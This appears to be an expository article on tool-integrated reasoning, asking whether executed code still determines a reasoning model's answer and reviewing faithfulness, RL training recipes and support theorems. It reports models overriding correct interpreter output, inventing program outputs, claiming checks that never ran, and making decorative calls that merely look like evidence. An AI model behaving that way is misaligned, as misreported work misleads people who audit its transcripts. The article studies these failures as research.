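# Tool-integrated reasoning in reasoning models: does running code still determine the answer?

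## From executed programs to code inside a chain of thought

In tool-integrated reasoning, a large language model works through a question in ordinary language and writes short programs, usually in Python, at points it chooses. Separate software runs each program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there until it writes an answer. Much of the research on the method concerns mathematics, where language models often set a problem up well but get the arithmetic wrong.

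The prose part is the chain of thought, a term that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* for a series of intermediate reasoning steps. They found that prompting a large Google model with eight worked examples containing such steps gave the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The term now covers all the natural-language text that a model writes before its final answer. A code interpreter is a sandbox that executes the code the model writes and returns the output as text.

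In the tool-integrated systems of 2022 and 2023, the model translated the question into a program, an interpreter ran it, and the output was the answer. Readers could see where the answer came from by reading the program. Today's reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, run code partway through their reasoning and then write the final answer themselves. Nothing in this design ensures that the program's output determines the answer, though readers who see both the program and its output may assume that it does.

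### Faithful, correct, proved

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that reads well but has no connection to how the model reached the prediction. Chains of thought can mislead in the same way. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reprint a GSM8K solution in which the model answers "0", a number that appears nowhere in the reasoning above it.

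An explanation can be faithful without being correct. A pupil who multiplies when he should have added, and shows his working, has given a faithful account of a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using the right answers to test for faithfulness, because an interpretation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

A faithful account also doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a program looks for the minimum of a function by trying every whole number from −10 to 10, and the system reports the smallest value it finds. The program faithfully shows where the answer came from, and the answer may well be right. A mathematician would still reject the solution, because the search doesn't rule out a smaller value between two whole numbers.

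### When the output was the answer

In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few example questions, each paired with a program but no final answer. In one question, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program sets `money_initial = 23`, multiplies the number of bagels by the price to get the money spent, and subtracts that from the initial amount. Given a new question, the model writes a similar program, with any prose in comments, which Python ignores. The interpreter runs the finished program once, and the result is the system's answer.

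Their motive was accuracy. When they replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits, the accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting with OpenAI's Codex model fell from 65.6% to below 25%, while the program-aided version fell from 72% to about 61%. They also compared the chains of thought for the small-number and large-number versions of 25 questions. In 16 cases the prose was nearly identical, which indicates that the model understood the harder question just as well but got the arithmetic wrong.

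Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) independently arrived at the same design in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They argued that a model that gets each addition right nine times in ten will get fifty in a row right less than 1% of the time, whereas a few lines of Python can loop through all fifty. When told to write a program, however, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning as comments and left little for the code to compute. They addressed this by lowering the probability of the "#" character that opens a comment.

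Lyu and colleagues designed Faithful CoT to be interpretable as well as accurate. In the first of its two stages, Translation, a language model turns the question into a mixture of prose, which splits it into subquestions, and formal code, which answers them. In the second, Problem Solving, a deterministic solver executes the code. The solver may be a Python interpreter, an engine for the logic language Datalog, or a planner that finds a sequence of actions for a household robot. When the team removed the solver and let the model state the answer itself, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 50.8 percentage points. On the robot tasks it rose by 2.9 points, perhaps because each step of the written chain there already corresponds to one action in the answer, leaving little to compute.

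In the notation of *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), the model maps a question q to a formal plan, S = f(q), and the solver maps the plan to an answer, a = solve(S). Because the solver's only input is S, nothing else the model wrote or computed can change the answer once S exists. Such a system is faithful by construction, meaning that its answer is the output of the program it shows.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim until somebody verifies it. The step from program to answer is easy to verify by reading the few lines of ordinary software that copy the interpreter's result into the answer field. In the step from question to program, however, f is the language model, and the guarantee never covered that step. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of limitations, calling the Translation stage "still opaque".

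Their examples show how much can happen in that stage. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model generates questions about the density of a pear and of water, answers both in prose, and writes the answers into Datalog as facts. The solver then works out the consequence, but all the facts about pears were supplied before it ran. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered "True", but its chain included the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Lyu and colleagues count that answer as faithful, which it is by their definition. On StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions that includes this one, human raters judged only 66.7% of the chains behind correct answers to be fully correct, although the raters were sometimes wrong.

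Some papers use "faithful" a little differently. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the same two-step design to logic problems, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct", a condition that the sense used so far does not require. If the formulation is wrong, the solver's derivation still produces the answer, but to a different problem. The distinction matters later because a model may run a correct program and then disregard the result, or run an incorrect program and follow its result exactly.

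Translation remains a weak point even with better models. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes a translate-then-solve system built around a solver that checks whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. The system includes extra machinery partly because models may introduce errors in translation. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem, in which "an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program".

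### The last piece of text

Even in 2022, the program's output could not always serve as the answer. Chen and colleagues give a multiple-choice question about two trains, for which the program returns 2.05, the number of hours until they meet, but the options are clock times. Choosing one requires converting 2.05 hours to two hours and three minutes, adding that to the 11 AM starting time and finding the matching option. For this one dataset, Chen and colleagues fed the program's output into a second prompt and let the model write the final answer. Logic-LM also allows a language model to translate the solver's result back into ordinary language.

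What had been an exception became the standard format with Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, whose name stands for tool-integrated reasoning agent. Their models, which they trained to imitate solutions by GPT-4, start with a piece of text r₁ that analyses the problem. Then comes a program a₁. The interpreter runs it and returns an output o₁, and the model reads everything so far and writes a further piece of text r₂. If r₂ contains an answer inside a "boxed" marker, the run stops. Otherwise another program follows, up to a limit of three rounds. Gou and colleagues write the complete run, or trajectory, as

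τ = r₁ a₁ o₁ … rₙ₋₁ aₙ₋₁ oₙ₋₁ rₙ

and add that rₙ contains the answer.

Because of that last rₙ, the answer is no longer guaranteed to be the program's output. In the program-aided systems, the answer was solve(S), which depended only on the program. In ToRA, the model samples the text containing the answer from a probability distribution conditioned on the question and all the preceding text, code and output. The output oₙ₋₁ may well be the most influential part of that context, but no step in the procedure compares the boxed number with it. The model can also give an answer in its first piece of text, r₁, which ends the run before any program exists.

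On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 scored 9.8 percentage points higher with Gou and colleagues' interleaved format than with programs alone, and 19.1 points higher than with prose alone. Text lets the model plan before it codes, repair a program that crashed, and tidy up an awkward result. It also helps when a question, or part of one, is hard to formalise (turn into code). But the same freedom to mix text with code means that the executed code is no longer guaranteed to determine the answer.

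Later models keep the loop. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning in nearly the same terms. The model reasons, writes code and receives the execution result, and it repeats these steps until it produces the final answer. These models differ from earlier ones mainly in how they learned to use the interpreter and in how much prose surrounds each call.

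### What the answer can depend on

The two designs look like this when written as chains of influence:

```
Program-aided:    question → program → output = answer

Tool-integrated:  question → text → code → output → answer
                  question → answer
                  text → answer
```

Statisticians call an intermediate step through which a cause has its effect a mediator. In the program-aided design the output is a mediator that nothing can bypass. Hold it at a given value, then change the question or the comments in the program however you like, and the answer stays where it was. The tool-integrated design keeps this route and adds two direct ones, because the model still has the question and its own earlier prose in view when it writes the answer. Hold the output fixed there, and the answer can still move. (With several rounds there are more arrows, since each output also feeds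 the text and code that come after it.)

An arrow marks only a possible influence. A model could copy the interpreter's result in every run, and its answers would then depend on execution just as PAL's do. But this would be a regularity in the model's behaviour, which researchers would have to measure for each model and perhaps for each type of problem. This measurement fits the proposal of Jacovi and Goldberg, who call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs.

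In practice, reasoning models sometimes reach an answer in text rather than through code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a pattern of "confirmatory tool usage", with an example in which Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large reasoning model, uses Python to check what it has already worked out instead of using it to solve the problem. Such a call may be decorative, meaning that its result makes no difference to the answer. But if the program had returned something else, the model might have gone back and found a mistake. A single trajectory in which the text and code agree isn't enough to tell whether the call was decorative.

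### A worked example

Xu and colleagues open with a problem small enough to do by hand: find a², where a is the smallest distance between the origin and a point on the curve y = x²/2 − 9.

A point on the curve has coordinates (x, x²/2 − 9), so its squared distance from the origin is x² + (x²/2 − 9)². With u = x², this becomes u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81, a parabola in u that opens upwards. Its slope, u/2 − 8, is zero at u = 16, which is allowed because u only has to be non-negative. The minimum squared distance is therefore 64 − 128 + 81 = 17. The nearest points are (4, −1) and (−4, −1), which both give 16 + 1 = 17.

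If a program-aided system is given this problem and its model writes a program that minimises the expression correctly, the interpreter returns 17. The system must then answer 17, because no later step could change the result.

In the run that Xu and colleagues reproduce, a tool-integrated model also received 17 from the interpreter, but its own reasoning had arrived at 18, and its final answer followed the reasoning. The model may have made a small slip, since 18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis (u = 18, y = 0), and these are easily mistaken for the closest points on the curve. The program in this transcript and its output are both correct, and neither accounts for the model's answer.

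### Where text can undo execution

There are four places in a trajectory at which this can happen, and the distance problem can illustrate all of them.

The code may fail to encode the question. If the model miscopies the curve as x²/2 + 9, with a plus sign, the quantity to minimise becomes u²/4 + 10u + 81, which is smallest at u = 0, and the interpreter returns 81 without an error message. The older systems had this weakness too. It is harder to notice when the code encodes hardly any of the question. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the question lists furniture, fridges and food and asks for the number of vegetables. The program adds up the quantities in a dictionary that already contains the right items. The interpreter computes only the sum, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2; the model decided what counts as a vegetable while writing the code. In the extreme case, the program is just `print(17)`.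 Its output determines the answer if the model copies it, but the program doesn't show where the 17 came from. A program-aided model usually had little room to work out a result before writing its code, whereas a reasoning model may have several pages.

When a trajectory contains several runs, the model has to choose among their outputs. If one program has a minus sign and returns 17, and another has a plus sign and returns 81, an executed program supports either answer, and the text between the runs determines which one the model gives. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues sampled 40 programs per question, but they took the majority answer, a fixed rule that anyone could check. ToRA averaged 1.02 rounds per problem, so it rarely had several outputs to choose from, whereas a model that calls the interpreter ten times has much more freedom to choose.

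An override is a final answer that departs from what the executed code returned, such as the 18 in place of 17. Xu and colleagues call this case "Tool Ignored", a label they reserve for runs in which the tool was right and the model's answer was wrong. Overrides can also help, as when a model gets 81 from the program with the wrong sign, rejects that result because the point (4, −1) is much closer, and answers 17. That answer still did not come from the execution, so helpful and harmful overrides count equally for the question of faithfulness. Auditors of transcripts also have to deal with borderline cases. If the program returns 4.123, the distance itself, and the model squares it and writes 17, the answer differs from the output but clearly rests on it, much like the clock time in the train puzzle.

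Finally, a model may report a run that never took place, for example by writing that it checked the result numerically and obtained 17 when the trajectory contains no call to the interpreter. A program-aided system cannot do this because it has no answer without a run. Gou and colleagues sorted 100 of ToRA's failures by hand and put 5% of them under "fabrication of numbers or answers", a category broad enough to include many kinds of invented results. A reader can catch a false report by checking the full trajectory for the call, but not from the final answer and a short written justification alone.

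## How reinforcement learning trains a model to use an interpreter

The ToRA models learned to mix prose and code by imitation. Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 solve training questions from GSM8K and MATH in the interleaved format, and kept the runs that ended in a correct answer without tool errors. They then trained smaller open models on the resulting 16,000 trajectories, raising the probability of each piece of text and code given everything before it. The models received the interpreter's outputs as context but were not trained to produce them.

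Most questions in this collection had only one worked example, so Gou and colleagues added a second stage, which they called output space shaping. They sampled 64 trajectories per question from the newly trained models and kept the valid ones. Because wrong solutions often begin well, they also cut the failed ones off at various lines and had a 34-billion-parameter teacher model finish them. The final training set of 69,000 trajectories combined GPT-4's runs, the models' own valid solutions and the teacher's corrections. A 7-billion-parameter ToRA model scored 44.6% on MATH with shaping and 40.2% without it.

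Shaping already selected a model's own attempts by whether the answer was right, much as reinforcement learning does. But it still relied on demonstrations, and *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) argues that demonstrations confine a model to the patterns of tool use they contain. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own ways of using the interpreter. Training makes the attempts that reach correct answers more likely and the others less likely.

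### One training step

A training step starts with a question whose correct answer the trainers know. The model generates several responses, often eight or sixteen. It writes each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it finishes a block of code. Software then detects the marker at the end of the code, pauses generation, runs the code in a sandbox and inserts the output into the response. The model continues with the output in its context, and either writes more code or gives its answer.

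If the code crashes, the error message goes into the response so the model can try to fix the program. Li, Zou and Liu include only the last line of the message, such as "NameError: name 'a' is not defined", because the rest is mostly irrelevant file paths.

The choice of marker affects the transcript. ToRL's software waits for the model to open an output block after its code. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* that a program may not run if the model forgets this marker. Their software looks for a complete code block instead. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, also stop generation as soon as a block is complete, to prevent the model from making up the output.

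When the response ends, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. In most of these systems, this comparison determines the entire reward, which is called an outcome reward. The code, its output and the prose affect the reward only through the final answer.

### From scores to updates

Several of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the others to the same question. If the G responses in a group receive rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of response i is

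Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, add a small constant to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. Every token that the model wrote in response i receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

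Suppose the question is the distance problem from the previous section, whose answer is 17, and a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The model writes four responses:

| Response | What happens | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The program returns 17, and the model reads its answer from the output | 17 | +1 | +1 |
| B | The model derives 17 by hand; its only program computes the height of the curve at x = 0, which it never uses | 17 | +1 | +1 |
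| C | The program returns 17, but the model follows a slip in its own prose | 18 | −1 | −1 |
| D | The model makes the same slip and writes no code | 18 | −1 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages equal the rewards. (If a wrong answer earned 0 instead of −1, the mean and the standard deviation would both be ½, and the advantages would come out the same.)

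After this update, when the interpreter returns 17, the model is more likely to answer 17, as it did in A, and less likely to answer 18, as it did in C. Outcome reward therefore discourages overriding a correct output, but it does so crudely, because the correct program in C also receives −1. The reward favours following the interpreter only when that leads to the right answer. With the mistaken program that returns 81, the model would earn +1 for rejecting the output and answering 17, and −1 for copying it.

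A and B receive the same advantage, even though running the code produced the answer in A and contributed nothing in B. The update therefore reinforces both calls, and changing the reward values for right and wrong answers would still give A and B the same advantage.

Over many responses, training can indirectly push the model towards real use of the interpreter. Suppose the model produces a group of eight responses to a harder question. Four rely on their programs and all succeed, while the other four work by hand alongside a useless call and only one succeeds. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29, so the responses that relied on code average +0.77 and the others average −0.77. If the hand calculations had all succeeded too, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The pressure exists only where relying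 on the program improves accuracy, so it depends heavily on which questions the trainers choose.

### Masking the interpreter's tokens

A response contains tokens from two sources, and the model wrote only some of them. Xue and colleagues write the training objective with a mask mᵢₜ, which is 1 if the model wrote token t of response i and 0 if the interpreter did:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Σₜ mᵢₜ) Σₜ mᵢₜ · min(ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ) ]

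Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and E averages over questions and sampled groups. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the response. Clipping this ratio to a narrow band around 1 limits how much the objective can gain from a large change in the token's probability.

Without the mask, the update would treat the interpreter's output as the model's own writing. In response A, it would raise the probability of the printed 17, training the model to guess what a program will return. In response C, it would lower the probability of the same correct output. Li, Zou and Liu give a similar reason for masking: it is meant to stop the model from memorising particular outputs instead of learning general patterns of reasoning. *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that masking greatly reduced the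 risk of training collapse.

The mask removes these tokens from the loss but leaves them in the context. The model still reads the 17, and the update still changes what it tends to write next, which is why training can affect overrides.

Masking does not solve every problem that interpreter outputs cause. Xue and colleagues found that these outputs can differ greatly from the text in a model's original training, and that the model's own writing becomes erratic after reading them. In one trajectory, the first turn was normal, the second and third contained stretches of improbable tokens, and the fourth was nonsense. Improbable tokens can destabilise training because their ratios are volatile. If an update moves a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, ρ is 100. If the advantage is also negative, the "min" in the objective selects the unclipped term, and the gradient can be very large.

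The shared advantage makes the problem worse, because a trajectory that goes well for three turns and breaks down in the fourth receives the same negative score for all four. Xue and colleagues observed that this pushes a model back towards single-turn responses, which have fewer chances to break down.

They exclude from the update any trajectory that contains a void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete code block nor a final answer. This test checks only the form of the output. Response B would pass because its program, though useless, is a complete code block.

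### Five recipes

ToRL, SimpleTIR, CoRT, ReTool (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and the system of Bai and colleagues all share this basic loop and mask the interpreter's output. They differ in where training starts and in how much tool use the model has already seen.

| Recipe | Starting model | Warm-up data | Reward | Limit per response | Other stabilising measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
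| ToRL, Li, Zou and Liu | Qwen2.5-Math base, 1.5B and 7B | None | +1 or −1 | 1 call by default | Isolated sandbox |
| ReTool, Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Text solutions rewritten to include code | +1 or −1 | 16,384 tokens | Supervised warm-up |
| SimpleTIR, Xue and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 7B and 32B | None | Success of the run | 5 turns, later 10 | Removal of runs with void turns |
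| CoRT, Li, Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Examples descended from 30 hand-edited solutions, or from 800 automatic ones | 1 or 0, with a small penalty for failed code | 15 calls | Supervised warm-up |
| Code-integrated reasoning, Bai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B | None | +1 or −1 | 2 calls, later 4 | Exact matching of code blocks, no entropy bonus |

Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models, and "B" stands for billions of parameters. ToRL, SimpleTIR and CoRT use GRPO. Feng and colleagues use PPO, an older algorithm with the same clipped ratio, and Bai and colleagues use a related algorithm, REINFORCE++. The choice of algorithm doesn't change the limitation in the four-response example, because none of their rewards measure whether the model used the output.

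Feng and colleagues made their warm-up data from text-only solutions. A prompted model replaced hand calculations with code and its results, and the team discarded any rewritten solution whose final answer was wrong. The model trained on this data for two epochs (complete passes) before reinforcement learning began. In many of these examples, a text-only model had originally worked out by hand the number that now appears to come from the interpreter. But in the text the new model learns from, the number does follow from an output, and the prose continues from it.

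Xue and colleagues object that a supervised warm-up can constrain what a model discovers later. They train from a base model, which has had no instruction training, and report that it learns behaviors such as cross-checking results and correcting its own mistakes. They also give every program a `final_answer` function that lets the model submit an answer directly from its code. A response that ends this way is much like one from the program-aided systems, because no text comes after the code to change the result.

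CoRT deals most directly with how a model treats an interpreter's output. When Li, Tang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 an interpreter, it often wasted effort by calculating at length in prose before writing any code, then rechecking the arithmetic without code after receiving a result. They went through 30 competition problems and inserted hints where these habits appeared, including "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations." People placed the hints by hand because language models were too imprecise at finding the right places.

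They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the edited solutions and sampled new solutions from it. They removed those that had wrong answers or showed either habit, then trained the model further on the rest. They used its solutions as warm-up data for a much smaller model, the only size they had the resources to train with reinforcement learning.

Unlike outcome reward, this filter can reject a correct solution for the way it handles the interpreter's result. To compare what models used code for, Li, Tang and colleagues had another language model label each program as calculating something new or verifying something already derived. After training on the hand-edited data, 48.9% of programs were for verification. For a comparison model whose training data came from a single general hint to use Python, they report 68.2% in one passage and 82.4% in another. Both figures are well above 48.9%,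 but the labels don't measure how often an output changed an answer.

Limits on calls also affect the transcripts, because once a ToRL model has used its allowance, the software ignores further requests and the response may contain programs that never ran. CoRT's software adds an instruction to continue without code. Bai and colleagues raise the allowance during training because, they argue, a fixed one makes a model settle too early on a narrow set of behaviours. To encourage exploration, they also drop the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model and loosen the upper clipping limit. They considered the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, too risky to combine with unpredictable outputs.

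Reinforcement learning makes models write more code. In ToRL, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% within the first 100 steps. In ReTool, it reached almost 98%, the programs grew nearly fivefold in length, and the calls came earlier in the response. Li, Zou and Liu also found an increase in the share of code written before the final answer, rather than afterwards to check it. This is modest evidence that the answers came to depend more on the code, since a program that runs after an answer cannot have produced it. However, the model may still have ignored the output of programs that ran earlier.

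### Penalties for code that fails

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToolRL* that outcome reward, which scores only whether the answer matches, gives too little feedback for learning tool use. They focus on choosing among several tools and filling in their parameters. For a single interpreter, the simplest addition to the reward is a score for whether the code runs.

CoRT's total reward is R = Rₐ + ωR_c. The accuracy term Rₐ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The code term R_c is −1 if every execution in the response fails and 0 otherwise, and ω sets its weight. Li, Tang and colleagues added this penalty to stop models from looping endlessly through broken programs. With ω = 0.1, the best accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, was 43.1%, compared with 37.9% without the penalty. Their version with hand-edited warm-up data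 improved from 38.3% to 41.0%. At ω = 0.5, training became erratic and performance got worse.

Li, Zou and Liu had tried a harsher penalty in ToRL, taking 0.5 off the reward of any response with code that failed to run, and saw no benefit. They suspect that the penalty encouraged trivially simple programs. The two results are compatible because ToRL's penalty was a quarter of the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer, whereas CoRT's successful one was a tenth. CoRT also left a model free to write a faulty program and then fix it.

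Neither penalty would change the four-response example. The programs in A, B and C ran without errors and D had no program, so the advantages would still be +1, +1, −1 and −1. Neither penalty would apply to a program consisting only of `print(17)`.

### Models that already think at length

Models that have already learned to write long chains of thought often don't use the interpreter. Cheng and colleagues gave two "thinking" versions of Qwen3 access to Python on difficult competition problems. The 4-billion-parameter version made an average of 0.07 calls per response, and the 30-billion-parameter version's average rounded to zero.

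Even when a model calls the interpreter, the call may come too late to help. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the larger model works through a counting problem in prose and gets 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then writes one program that contains the same wrong assumptions. The program uses integer division, which hides the error by silently dropping the fraction, and returns 75. The model gives 75 as its answer, but the correct answer is 88. The final answer matches the interpreter's output, though the error came from the earlier prose reasoning.

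Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behaviour that never appears in the samples. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied ToRL's method to the smaller thinking model, and the trained model made no interpreter calls on any of three test sets. The paper's own system, DART, creates the missing samples by inserting calls into ongoing reasoning.

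DART begins with two ordinary responses. It looks for places where a clause has just ended and the model is most uncertain about the next token. At one of these places, it adds a hint that ends by opening a code block, so the model has to write a program. The interpreter runs the program, and the model completes the response. DART does this twice at that place, then twice at each of two more, for a total of eight responses. Each new response shares its beginning with an existing one, so the responses form a tree.

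Each segment s of the tree has a value r(s), the fraction of the complete responses passing through it that end correctly. Its advantage is

A(s) = [r(s) − r(root)] + [r(s) − r(parent)]

The first bracket compares the segment with the whole tree, and the second compares it with the segment it grew from. Suppose both original responses are wrong, but two new branches with code that start halfway through the first response are right. Two of the four responses succeed, so r(root) is 1/2. Three responses share the opening of the first one, and two of them succeed, so the value of that opening is 2/3. Each branch with code has an advantage of 1/2 + 1/3, or about +0.83. The original text-only continuation gets −1/2 − 2/3, or about −1.17, and the shared opening gets about +0.33 even though one of its continuations failed.

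Ordinary GRPO would have given the whole failed response a single negative score. DART's comparison is also better evidence that the call helped, because the branches are identical up to the point where they split. The evidence is still imperfect because the advantage covers the hint, the program and all the text after it, so a branch that ignored the program's output and happened to reason well would receive the same credit. After training, the smaller model averaged 10.68 calls per problem on the 2024 AIME without any hints.

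Cheng and colleagues used imitation first, then reinforcement learning. They chose GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes many short programs and builds on earlier results. They favoured problems on which the teacher did much better with Python than without it. However, when they trained a student only on trajectories with tools, it wrote as if it were running code even when it had no interpreter. In one response it wrote a program, invented the output and used it as evidence for the next step. It eventually entered a loop that repeated more than 1,500 times. Mixing in text-only solutions reduced the problem.

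The length of the imitation stage also affected whether reinforcement learning stayed stable. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it was stable after eight epochs of imitation but eventually collapsed after one or sixteen. Cheng and colleagues explain that after one epoch the model called the tool often but hadn't learned how to benefit from it, and that after sixteen it had begun to copy quirks of its teacher. They also had to update the model only on responses from its current version. Training collapsed when they split each batch of responses among four successive updates, which meant that the later updates used responses from a slightly older version.

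For the reinforcement-learning stage, they kept the outcome reward and allowed up to 128 interpreter calls. They did not reward tool use directly, because such a reward is hard to weight and a model may learn to earn it by making pointless calls. Instead, they assembled 4,325 very hard problems, because they expected a model to use the interpreter where prose alone fails. This is the same indirect pressure as in the eight-response example, and it is weaker on problems the model can also solve without running code.

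### OpenAI's o-series

OpenAI has not published a training recipe for its o-series comparable to those above, with the reward, warm-up data, call limits and treatment of the interpreter's tokens. Li, Zou and Liu list o1 among the models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Li, Tang and colleagues say that o3 and o4-mini use code interpreters to improve their mathematics but do not expose their detailed reasoning traces. Without those traces, outside researchers cannot check whether a final answer matches the interpreter's output that came before it.

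## What can be proved about adding an interpreter

Training can make a model call an interpreter more often, but the number of calls doesn't show what the interpreter adds. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that an interpreter lets a model do things a text-only model cannot. One proof concerns results a model can't guess, and the other concerns computations too long to write out.

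### Support

For a question x, the support of a model with distribution p is the set of all trajectories y that the model could produce:

supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

The empirical support at a threshold ε leaves out the very rare ones:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

A response that a model writes once in 10,000 attempts is in the model's support but outside its empirical support at ε = 0.001.

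Lin and Xu adapted these definitions from Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, who ask whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions or only makes it more reliable at finding old ones. The "leash" is a theorem that Lin and Xu cite from that work: training cannot lead a text-only model to a response that had zero probability beforehand. They claim that an interpreter breaks the leash. Their theorem states that for some ε and some family of problems,

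supp_ε(q_text) ⊂ supp_ε(p_TIR)

where q_text is the text-only model and p_TIR the tool-integrated one. The symbol ⊂ makes two claims. Everything in the first set is also in the second (inclusion), and the second contains something extra (strictness).

### Guessing the output of a random oracle

The proof of strictness uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box H. For each new input, H returns a random string of m bits, and it returns the same string whenever that input comes up again. Suppose that answering a question requires H(x). The tool-integrated model calls H and reads the result. The text-only model has to guess, and it succeeds with probability 2^−m. Lin and Xu assume that the underlying language model is the same in both cases. If y* is a trajectory containing the call, the correct output and the answer, then

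q_text(y* | x) = 2^−m · p_TIR(y* | x)

For m = 20, 2^m is 1,048,576. If the tool-integrated model writes y* in one run out of ten, the text-only model writes it about once in ten million runs. Any ε between those two probabilities separates the two models.

Lin and Xu's argument for inclusion has a gap. They point out that the tool-integrated model can reproduce any text-only response by never calling the tool, so it can give that response a non-zero probability. This establishes inclusion for full support, but the theorem is about empirical support, and a non-zero probability can still be below ε. Suppose a text-only model gives some response with probability 0.02, and a model trained to use tools calls the interpreter in 90% of its runs and otherwise writes as the text-only model does. The tool-trained model then gives the same response with probability 0.002. At ε = 0.01, the response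 is in the text-only model's empirical support but not in the tool-trained model's.

Assuming that both systems share the same language model closes most of this gap. A response without any calls has the same probability in both systems. If a response contains calls and their correct outputs, it is at least as probable with the tool as without it, because the interpreter supplies those outputs with certainty, while the text-only model has to generate them token by token. Inclusion therefore holds at every threshold for these responses. It fails only for responses in which the text-only model writes a program and generates an incorrect output that a working interpreter would never return.

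The repaired theorem compares the same model with and without an interpreter. It doesn't guarantee that a model keeps all its text-only abilities after training with tools. In Lin and Xu's tests, the text-only model solved a few problems that the model trained with tools missed.

Lin and Xu also conclude that the full support expands, but this doesn't follow. Since 2^−m is greater than zero, y* was already in the text-only model's support. More generally, Wu and colleagues point out in the current version of their paper that a language model gives every permitted finite response some positive probability. Training can't change which responses have a non-zero probability, but it can make rare ones much more common, even without a tool. If a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 tries, and training multiplies the weight of each correct response by 100 relative to the wrong ones,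 its success rate rises to about 9%.

The leash therefore describes a tendency rather than a strict limit. In most of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, models stopped solving more questions after reinforcement learning than they started solving. One model no longer solved 175 questions that its starting model could solve given many attempts, but it solved 48 that the starting model could not.

However, text-only training would make no progress on the oracle. With groups of eight responses per question, as in Lin and Xu's experiments, a model guessing 20 bits would need about 131,000 groups on average to find one success, and that success would provide no information about H on any other input.

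### Real functions

No sandbox contains a random oracle. In a plain-language summary, Lin and Xu (2025) use the example of a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a scrambled-looking string of fixed length. A hash function such as SHA-256 follows a public recipe, so a model could in principle carry out the steps in prose, although Lin and Xu write that a text-only model can only guess the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews proofs that transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, can simulate any Turing machine, and hence any computer program, if there is no limit on the length of their chain of thought.

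Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that many such proofs use a different transformer for each input length. They prove that a single fixed transformer with finite numerical precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought, but that an agent combining such transformers with memory and simple tools can carry out any computation. This limit concerns inputs of unbounded length, so it doesn't rule out hashing a short word without running code, where the obstacles are the length of the computation and the risk of a mistake.

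The guessing argument fits better when a tool returns information that the model cannot work out, such as the contents of an unseen file. Lin and Xu themselves extend the argument to search engines and databases.

### The cost of writing a computation out

The budget argument covers ordinary computation. In Lin and Xu's simplest example, a program loops through ten million numbers and checks each one. The code takes a few dozen tokens however many numbers there are. A text-only model following the same procedure would have to write out every check. Even at one token each, that is ten million tokens, about 610 times the 16,384-token response limit in their experiments.

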